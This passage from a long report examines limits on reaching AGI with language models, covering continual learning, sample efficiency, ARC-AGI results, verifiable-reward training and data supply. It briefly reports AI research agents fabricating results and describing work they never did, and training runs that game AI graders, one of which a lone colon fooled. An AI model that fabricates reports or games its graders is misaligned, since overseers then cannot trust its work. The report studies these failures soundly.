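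This is strong evidence that loss of plasticity is a soft limit, at least for small networks. It does not by itself support the claim about forgetting, because the experiment measured accuracy only on each new task, not on old ones. A unit that matters only for an old task may look useless during a new one, and the algorithm could then erase it. Sutton may have a solution to forgetting that builds on the same ideas, but showing this would require a network that remembers its old tasks. Simpler methods can also reduce loss of plasticity, and *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that language models already use two of them, normalization layers and a steady shrinking of the weights during training.

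### Whether notes and retraining are enough

Others think companies can get most of the benefit without a new kind of learner. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted by Transformer, expects larger systems to produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models would transform society even without continual learning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

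Some argue that a line of models can keep learning even though each model is frozen. A context of ten million tokens could hold roughly everything a talkative person says in a year. An agent could keep notes on one customer or project, look them up when needed, and pass the most useful lessons to the model's developer, which would train the next model on them a few months later. Some products already work partly like this. Chatbots store personal details, and coding agents read files of instructions that they or their users have written. Cursor, which makes programming software, has trained its Composer model on data from real use and released new weights as often as every five hours.

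The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists tests for systems that learn through notes and saved skills as well as through weights. One of them, SkillFlow, uses a series of 166 tasks from 20 families to check whether an agent's library of skills keeps improving and whether new entries spoil old ones.

This approach works for facts and preferences. To remember that a traveller needs a window seat, a system only has to save a sentence and retrieve it at the right time, and it makes no practical difference whether the fact is stored in a file or in the weights. Forgetting such things is therefore a soft limit for an LLM-based system. But Forrester noted that GPT-6 Astra lacks lasting memory, which suggests that current products do not yet save and reuse experience as well as a human assistant does.

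It is still disputed whether large language models can acquire deep new understanding after training. Retraining every few months can add knowledge of a new field to a model's weights once people have written enough about it. If the field has no textbook yet, the models would have to write one, starting from notes that they would not understand if Byrnes is right.

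## The amount of data needed to learn

A model that could write its own textbook for a new field would still have to learn from it, and current training methods usually need far more than one book. Sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves per example, is separate from continual learning. A spam filter that adjusts its weights every night keeps learning for years, but it may need thousands of messages to recognize a new kind of spam. A chatbot with frozen weights can learn an invented code from three examples, but it loses the code when the conversation ends.

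A language model's sample efficiency, or how much it learns from a given amount of data, differs between training, when examples change its weights, and use, when examples are in its context window. Models need vastly more data than people do during training, but in use they have matched people's sample efficiency on at least one demanding test.

### Counting the words

Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes 210 million words by the age of 18. Patel puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the gap "close to a million fold". The ratio is that high only for a model trained on about 200 trillion tokens. It is about 150,000 for 30 trillion tokens and 50,000 for 10 trillion, so the gap is roughly five to six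 orders of magnitude.

Children learn from even less data. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would reach 105 million words by age four, and estimates that the true number is at least ten times lower.

These ratios compare everything a model reads with everything a person hears and reads, not the amounts each needs to learn the same skill. From its trillions of tokens, the model also learns organic chemistry, case law and dozens of programming languages, a combination no single person knows. The gap is smaller for fluent English alone. In 2019, GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences after training on roughly 9 billion tokens (not counting repeated passes), about 45 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

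Patel's comparisons of single skills are harder to explain away. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's 16 earlier years all count as practice. AI developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill they want a pretrained model to have, but an educated adult can learn a new programming language with far fewer teachers. In reinforcement learning, the model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

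### Evolution, the senses and the size of the brain

The human genome is too small to store the brain's learned connections. It has about 3 billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. This weakens the objection that evolution gave people billions of years of pretraining. The genome can hold a design for a good learner, including what to pay attention to and what to treat as success, and Patel thinks evolution supplied this design. If so, evolution would explain why people need so little data, and developers would have to find a comparably good design some other way.

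Counting sensory data changes the figures more. Patel estimates that sight, hearing and touch bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the gap with a 30-trillion-token model to a factor of between about 100 and 3,000. LeCun's comparison in bytes removed the gap altogether, so the result depends a lot on how sensory data is converted into tokens. Still, the example of people born blind suggests that sensory data is not the main reason people learn efficiently. Patel also cites deaf people, but that example is weaker because a deaf child in a signing family sees plenty of language.

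The brain also has around 100 trillion synapses, about 20 times the number of weights Patel attributes to leading models, and larger models do learn more from each token. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how much this helps. The best-known one, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022 with their model Chinchilla, gives the loss as

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. Making the model infinitely large removes the middle term but leaves the last one alone. If developers had chosen N and D to get the lowest loss for their computing budget, the middle term would be 0.82 times the last one. An infinitely large model could then reach the same loss with 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5 times less data, which Patel rounds to ten.

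That calculation understates how much data current models could save, because companies keep them small so that they are cheap to run. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, leading models train on up to 100 times as much data as would be optimal by this standard. By the same formula, making such a model larger could cut the data it needs by a factor of about 140. This is far short of 150,000, so size alone cannot close the gap if the formula holds that far beyond the models it was fitted to. The formula describes one way of training, though, and a different method could have a different curve.

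### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, his formula averages the following ratio over many tasks:

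difficulty of generalizing / (built-in knowledge + experience).

If two systems learn to solve a new kind of puzzle equally well, one from three examples and the other from three million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Under that definition, poor sample efficiency alone would rule out AGI. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, it would matter only if it left a system without some ability that an adult has.

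Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on small grids of coloured squares. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. Solvers need only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. In a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues, people recruited online solved an average of about 64% of the public evaluation puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most AI approaches stayed below 20% until 2024, when the contest winner reached 55.5%. Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5% in June 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and several later models have tied it.

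ARC-AGI-2 (2025) uses the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. The average person in ARC Prize's trials solved around 60% of the puzzles, and every puzzle was solved by at least two people. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%, at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the 2026 contest, which requires systems to run offline on limited hardware, scored 91.25%.

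### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games without instructions, comes closest to measuring sample efficiency directly because it counts the actions a player takes to finish each level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calculates the score for a level by dividing the human action count by the system's and squaring the result. If a typical successful person needs 10 actions and the system needs 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1%. A low score can therefore come from slow learning as well as from failing to finish.

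About 500 members of the public set the human baseline, and people can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*). The record was 1.5% at the start of June (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026) and 30.2% in late July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The costs below are for a whole run of the test.

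| 2026 | Model | Standard software | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% ($5,200) | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% (about $10,000) | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% ($26,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

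Some of the early failures were due to memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official software. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the software kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed it when it grew too long. Chollet regards such settings as fair if they are general-purpose and available to all users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

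With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after models could finish the games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an offline system that also scored well, without training any weights on the test games. It reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics processor. The system tested guesses about each game's rules in short bursts of actions and wrote the confirmed and rejected ones to files.

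As late as 24 November, Patel named fast mastery of new video games as one of the key differences between humans and current AIs. That is no longer true for games like those in ARC-AGI-3, which are small and turn-based, with fixed rules and definite goals. He may still be right about commercial video games, which can last dozens of hours and demand quick reactions.

Whether Astra's result meets Chollet's definition depends on what counts as experience. If only the actions in a new game count, Astra learns at least as efficiently as people. If the trillions of tokens it trained on beforehand also count, it is far less efficient, even when a lifetime of experience is counted for people. Counting only the actions is more relevant for predicting how a finished system will handle a new task. Including the training data shows how much data it took to build a system that handles new tasks so well,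 and whether developers could do the same in a field with little data.

### Learning from less

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a stricter track. In the first year, the best entries did as well as some models trained on far more text, but mainly on tests of grammar and simple language understanding. Presenting easy text before hard text, as people do with children, mostly did not help. In 2024, the organizers found that scores rose with the computation used, and no entry that learned from both images and text beat the organizers' baselines.

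Training on the same text repeatedly also helps, up to a point. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a collection were almost as good as the same amount of new text, but that further passes helped less and less. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues worked with 200 million tokens, about as many as Patel's person encounters by adulthood. They used larger models, penalized large weights much more heavily than usual to discourage memorization, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that with unlimited computation this would match a standard approach with about five times as much data, which is a real gain but small compared with a factor of 150,000.

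Data efficiency has improved more on narrower tasks. EfficientZero, a game-playing program from 2021, reached a typical human score on a set of Atari games after two hours of play on each, about 1/500 of the play that the deep Q-network needed for similar results. It did this by practising inside its own learned model of the game. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 ARC puzzles, with the answers to the test puzzles hidden. The network solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Learning these puzzles therefore does not require training on internet text, though a network trained this way can do nothing else.

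Recent progress in large language models seems to come more from better text than from better ways of learning from it. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. A recipe includes the network's design and the method for adjusting its weights. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

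These savings are in computation, not data. If developers shrink the model and the data in equal proportion, 3.7 times less computation means about half as many tokens, since √3.7 ≈ 1.9. By this rough estimate, six years of better public recipes barely narrowed the gap between models and people in how much data they need.

The Dwarkesh Podcast study has limits that favour data. Careful filtering probably matters more for small models, which have little capacity to waste, and the main benefit of many new recipes was to make much larger training runs possible at all. The tests also reward knowledge of ordinary web prose. The Pile, a collection rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than an older set of web pages, probably for that reason. Still, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may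 come from better data. Most of the collections in Patel and Han's study were selections from the same crawl of the web, so this kind of improvement cannot continue indefinitely. (How much text remains is a question of supply.)

### Learning once and copying the result

A company may not care how much data a model needs, because it pays for training once and can then run as many copies as it likes. Patel points out that nobody would train a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before writing one. A model can do that reading in parallel, and its developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions. This argument is strong for jobs that many people do. If the expert examples needed to teach a model a job cost $50 million and a million people did that job, the cost would be $50 per worker.

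Spending the same $50 million to replace the six operators of one old chemical plant would come to more than $8 million per operator. Even then, there might not be enough examples to buy, since a given fault may have occurred only twice in the plant's history and its pipework may be unique. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly distinguishes common jobs from roles that only one person fills. In a common job, 1,000 people who recorded their screens and wore cameras could supply 300 years of experience within four months, but to learn a role that only one person fills, an AI would have to shadow that person, as an apprentice does.

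Firms may also refuse to hand over their data, because their competitors could end up using a model trained on it. AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data. Forethought expects exclusive deals, in which a firm's data trains only the copy that the firm uses. That would protect the firm but give up much of the advantage of copying, since each firm's model would have to learn from that firm's records alone.

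Copying doesn't help with new knowledge either. Models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, whereas a technique that an AI invented last week might have a single write-up. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax" on automated AI research. It expects this to slow research but not stop it, since AI systems could generate many worked examples. It also expects automated researchers to discover learning methods at least as efficient as people's. It argues that these methods would carry over to physical jobs even if they were developed on digital tasks, because learning methods transfer better than trained networks do. For example, AlphaZero's method learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go.

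People are evidence that such efficient learning is physically possible, and EfficientZero and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that machines can match people in restricted settings. The limit is therefore soft, as far as anyone can tell. But Astra could try an action in a game and see the result at once, while an apprentice at a chemical plant may wait months for a rare fault and cannot cause one just to see what happens. Forethought's forecast that AI could do most work in competitive industries within a year of an explosion in AI research assumes a learner that nobody has built yet. Until someone does, the plant has to rely on what a model can pick up in its context window and keep in its notes.

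## Training where results are hard to check

Language models have made their fastest recent progress in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer within seconds. Critics doubt that skill learned from such checks will extend to designing a house or running a research project, where success is slow to appear or is a matter of judgement.

### How training with automatic checks works

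Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is reinforcement learning in which a program does the scoring. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described it as the "de facto new major stage" of training in 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). One round might go as follows:

1. Software picks a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with a set of tests.
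2. The model writes eight attempts, each with its own chain of thought.
3. A checking program gives 1 to each attempt with the right result and 0 to the others.
4. The software subtracts the average score. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
5. Training makes every token of the right attempts a little more probable and every token of the wrong ones a little less probable.

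The updated model then goes on to other problems. Karpathy notes that models trained this way start breaking problems into intermediate calculations on their own. But a right answer reached through a faulty step makes that step more likely too. Training favors good steps only over many attempts, because they lead to right answers more often. If all eight attempts fail, every number in step 4 is zero and the model learns nothing.

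The method therefore needs a very large number of attempts, a fast and reliable check, and a model that already succeeds sometimes. Mathematics and code meet all three conditions. A program can compare two numbers, run a test or check a proof in Lean, and a pretrained model already gets some answers right.

Sceptics accept that this training works, but argue that most valuable work can't be checked this way and that ability gained on checkable tasks will not transfer to the rest. If they are right on both points and no other kind of training fills the gap, LLM-based systems could become superhuman at mathematics but remain mediocre at much of what employers pay for.

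### Tasks that nobody can repeat

Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that a training task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a thousand copies of the model can attempt it in parallel from exactly the same starting point. His main example is using ordinary websites and office programs. Verifying that an agent has ordered the right item from a shop is easy, yet progress on such tasks had been much slower than in coding. Patel thinks one reason is that Amazon would block a thousand bots practising on its checkout page.

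| Task | Checking the result | Repeating the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in a program with tests | Automatic, in seconds | Cheap |
| Order an item from an online shop | Automatic, in seconds | Cheap only in a copy of the shop |
| Design a logo that a client likes | Needs a person | Cheap, apart from the person's time |
| Win a court case | Clear, but after months or years | Impossible |

Developers can build copies of shops and email programs, and Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can build these copies cheaply. But nobody can rerun a lawsuit or an election a thousand times, changing one decision each time to see which mattered. People who are good at litigation or campaigning learned from a handful of cases. The second condition thus results from poor sample efficiency in training, and a learner that needed fewer examples would largely avoid it.

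Patel says the leading companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce an agent that can work out how to operate in any field within a single session. He says whether they are right is "an open empirical question".

### New abilities or better odds

If training with automatic checks adds no new ability even in mathematics, it is hard to see how it could add any elsewhere. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training to test whether it adds new ability. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

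If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 1% and k = 256, this is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. A model that rarely succeeds on a single attempt may therefore solve nearly every problem if it has enough attempts. The table shows how training could improve one figure and worsen the other on an imaginary set of 100 problems.

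| | Chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% on all 100 problems | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 90% on 70 problems, 0% on 30 | 63% | 70% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and questions about pictures, using models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models solved more problems when each had one attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an untrained model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell. The untrained models could solve almost every problem that their trained versions could.

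Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest problems. Of 25 such school-level problems that the untrained model answered, 24 had at least one attempt with sound reasoning. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to produce reasoning it could already produce, and narrows its range. Training a small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one did widen its range.

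The evidence is good for the models they tested, but those models were small and most of the training runs were short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer, more than 2,000 steps, on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with measures to keep its answers varied. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed in every attempt. Gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the starting model was already strong, success over many attempts stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

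Lifan Yuan and colleagues looked for new ability in a more controlled setting in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They first taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two of them in succession. The model learned to chain more operations than it had practised. The skill also carried over to a different kind of task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also answers yes to Yue and colleagues' question, for training that follows a curriculum, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones.

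The distinction between gaining new abilities and using existing ones more reliably also matters less on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will finish about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 95%, it will finish 36% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but nobody would have said it could do the task. The proofs of 2026 are far longer than 20 steps, and a model with only pretraining is very unlikely to have produced them in any practical number of attempts. The results of Yue and colleagues are therefore weak evidence for a ceiling, though they suggest that short training runs on familiar problems mostly make existing abilities more reliable.

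### Freelance projects

A model that gets better at mathematics may not get better at drawing floor plans or making advertisements. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had completed, most of which were sold through the freelance platform Upwork. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each consists of the client's brief, the input files and the finished human work. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took over 100 hours.

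Three people compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. They spend 11 minutes on average. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

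That is a very large gain in 13 months on work that no program could mark, and it counts heavily against the strongest form of the claimed limit. Developers may also have trained their models on design and office work scored by people, so the gain is not clean evidence of transfer from mathematics and code. Some of it probably came from fixing mechanical faults. In 2025, 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. One video ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. A program can catch such errors more easily than it can identify the 46% of submissions that were simply poor.

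The index also leaves out some of the work that is hardest to train for. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring and other projects that involve talking to the client, team jobs such as project management, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. A score of 100% would not show that AI could do all remote work. But hardly any adult could do all the architecture, animation and audio editing in the index, so a system could fail many of these projects and still meet a definition of AGI based on what one educated person can do.

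### Research without a right answer

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but report that in their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers leading agents wrote.

Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a reprint of a *Nature* news report, describes what appears to be the same study. Kapoor's team took two papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference and gave the research question behind each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days and $3,000 of computing credit. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to build a fault detector for a type of neural network. The original authors graded the agent's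 papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments, wrote plausible literature reviews and caught some of its own fabrications. But it committed to a hypothesis too early and did not backtrack when a method failed. It also reviewed its own work too leniently and left much of its time and computing budget unused. Some other researchers blamed the software around the model for guiding it too little. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly.

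Other studies have found similar results. For *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents each write 15 papers on unpublished research directions supplied by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful.

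An experiment by Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, suggests that the difficulty of checking results is only part of the problem. They asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the agents had never seen. A program could measure the result exactly, but after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the best attempt achieved only 15% of the published method's gain. The agents lacked a good idea, or enough cheap attempts to find one by chance, which fits Patel's second condition better than the first.

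These studies show a gap but not that it is growing, which would take repeated measurements on both kinds of task. Kapoor and colleagues plan to make those measurements. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. In one test he cites, models score over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and are graded on how closely their scores match those of experts. If the trend since 2023 continued, they would match human experts in the first half of 2028. On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

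Todd makes a good case that progress is broad. His examples are biased, though, because a task can appear on a chart only if somebody has found a way to score it, and developers can then train for that score. Some of his other evidence doesn't measure quality, such as the fact that partly AI-written books now earn about a tenth of book revenue. Todd acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other abilities.

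### Rubrics and AI graders

Developers can also try to make open-ended work checkable with a rubric, which divides a judgement into smaller ones. A rubric for an answer to a medical question might include whether the answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction, tells the patient when to seek help, and avoids a definite diagnosis. A second language model checks each item, and the total score becomes the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model this way. On a test of medical answers, the model scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a single overall mark from an AI grader.

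Rubrics work less well when quality is hard to put into words. Mazeika and colleagues tried them for the freelance projects and abandoned them, since a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They also rejected AI graders because judging a project can mean opening dozens of files, playing a game or walking through a 3D model. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an AI system for reviewing research papers "cannot be trusted in isolation".

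Training makes a grader's weaknesses worse because it rewards whatever the grader scores highly. Leo Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022 by treating one large scoring model as the true standard and training smaller models to imitate its scores. When they optimized a language model against an imitation, the true score rose at first and later fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some AI graders accepted answers containing little more than a colon or the words "Thought process:". Larger graders and fresh human checks can delay such failures, but they add to the cost of every attempt.

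Patel prefers on-policy self-distillation, which needs no grader. A model works with somebody for a week, and training then moves what it learned from its context window into its weights, much as Doc-to-LoRA does with a document. Every token provides a signal, whereas an automatic check provides one number for a whole attempt. But if the model drew the wrong lesson from a lost court case, self-distillation would train the mistake into its weights. Patel also suggests, more speculatively, that a model could build a simulation of its workplace and practise there. The practice would be only as good as the simulation, and a courtroom is much harder to simulate realistically than a game.

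### Work that is better than its judges

Even careful human graders may misjudge work that they could not do or understand themselves. Genewein and colleagues list this evaluation problem among their bottlenecks, since scoring has to keep up with systems that are better than the graders. If a system proposed an economic policy that no economist would have thought of, experts might reject it because it looked wrong, or accept it because it was argued persuasively. Training on their verdicts would then reward policies for sounding right to economists.

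The freelance index may have a mild form of this problem. Its judges agreed 94% of the time in 2025, but nearly all the work was bad enough to reject, so even careless judges would have agreed often. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced judges and allowing more time.

Checking work is often easier than doing it, so graders can sometimes judge work they could not have produced. A mediocre chess player cannot judge a grandmaster's move but can see who won the game, and Lean can check a proof that no mathematician would have found. Where there is no final result or formal check, a grader can use AI assistance, such as a second model that looks for errors in the first one's work. This helps only if the second model finds the important errors and the grader can recognize them as errors. The evaluation problem would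 affect any kind of AI, and human committees face a version of it when they judge work that only its author fully understands. It is mainly an obstacle to going far beyond human ability, because experts can still judge work at the level of a well-educated adult or even another expert.

### Measuring transfer

Nobody has proved that ability cannot spread from checkable tasks to open-ended ones, so there is no case for calling this a hard limit. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance projects suggests that the limit is soft for work that a person can judge in a few minutes. The limit is disputed for research, strategy and other work whose value becomes clear only after months or years. Patel says that reasoning models, first built for school mathematics and simple code, are now useful in many fields. But he also says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem and still can't be his video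 editor.

Comparing released models cannot show whether training on checkable tasks improves open-ended work, because companies train them on undisclosed mixtures of tasks. A better experiment would give several copies of one pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone. Experts would then judge a business plan, a research proposal and a building design from each copy, without knowing which copy had produced them. If quality kept rising with the amount of training, companies could improve open-ended work by buying more computation for checkable tasks. If it levelled off early, each field would need its own examples and judges, and progress would be slowest where both are scarce.

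## Supplies of data, computing power, energy and money

Extra attempts, longer reasoning and larger models have weakened many of the limits described so far, but all three use more computing power. Developers could run out of text, chips, electricity or money before LLM-based systems reach AGI, even if nothing in the design prevents it. Such a shortage is a soft limit, but it could last for decades. How much it matters depends on how much the next improvement costs and how fast that cost is falling.

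### What a scaling law predicts

Developers use scaling laws to forecast how much a larger training run will help. A simple one is

L = E + A/C^a,

where L is the loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and E, A and a are constants. E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, A/C^a, is the reducible error.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the reducible error of OpenAI's early language models fell with computation raised to a power of about 0.05. At that rate, halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that pace each halving would take ten years, since 4^10 is also about a million.

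The computation needed depends heavily on the exponent, and 0.05 is at the pessimistic end. The 2020 fit had no floor E, so the whole loss counted as reducible. The later Chinchilla formula includes a floor. If developers balance model size against data, its two exponents combine to 0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.15, and halving the reducible error takes about 90 times as much computation, or a little over three years of fourfold annual growth. Returns diminish under both fits, but the next halving looks unachievable only under the 2020 one.

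Prediction error is also different from ability. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens need no reasoning. Suppose a 1,000-token story gives the arrival time of the 9:40 train once. If a model's probability for the correct "11" rises from 0.1 to 0.9, its loss at that token falls by 2.2, but its average loss over the story falls by only 0.002. The change would be almost invisible on a scaling curve, even though the model would now usually get the arrival time right.

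Reinforcement learning and written reasoning can raise ability while the loss of the underlying pretrained model stays the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. GPT-5.2 is nonetheless clearly more capable. A flattening scaling curve is therefore poor evidence that ability has stopped growing.

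Reinforcement learning also uses computing power and might face its own shortage. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at the current rate for only one or two years. Progress had not slowed by April 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of progress had sped up, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming. The fourth showed no acceleration, but it allowed only five attempts at writing working code, without tools.

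### The supply of text

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of public human text were good enough to train on, after allowing for some repetition. They expected language models to exhaust this supply between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if companies trained small models on unusually large amounts of text.

Companies have done that. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) refers to training sets of hundreds of trillions of tokens, about the size of the whole estimated stock, although some of the text in those sets is probably machine-made. The estimate looks roughly right so far as a forecast of when text would become scarce. Some people took it to mean that progress would stall, which has not happened.

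Better selection has stretched the supply of data, but developers who filter a collection very strictly have to repeat what is left dozens of times. Patel and Han cite evidence that this works less well than using a larger collection of lower average quality. They warn that the main driver of pretraining progress will stall if synthetic data (text written by models) helps only a little, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

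### Training on text that models wrote

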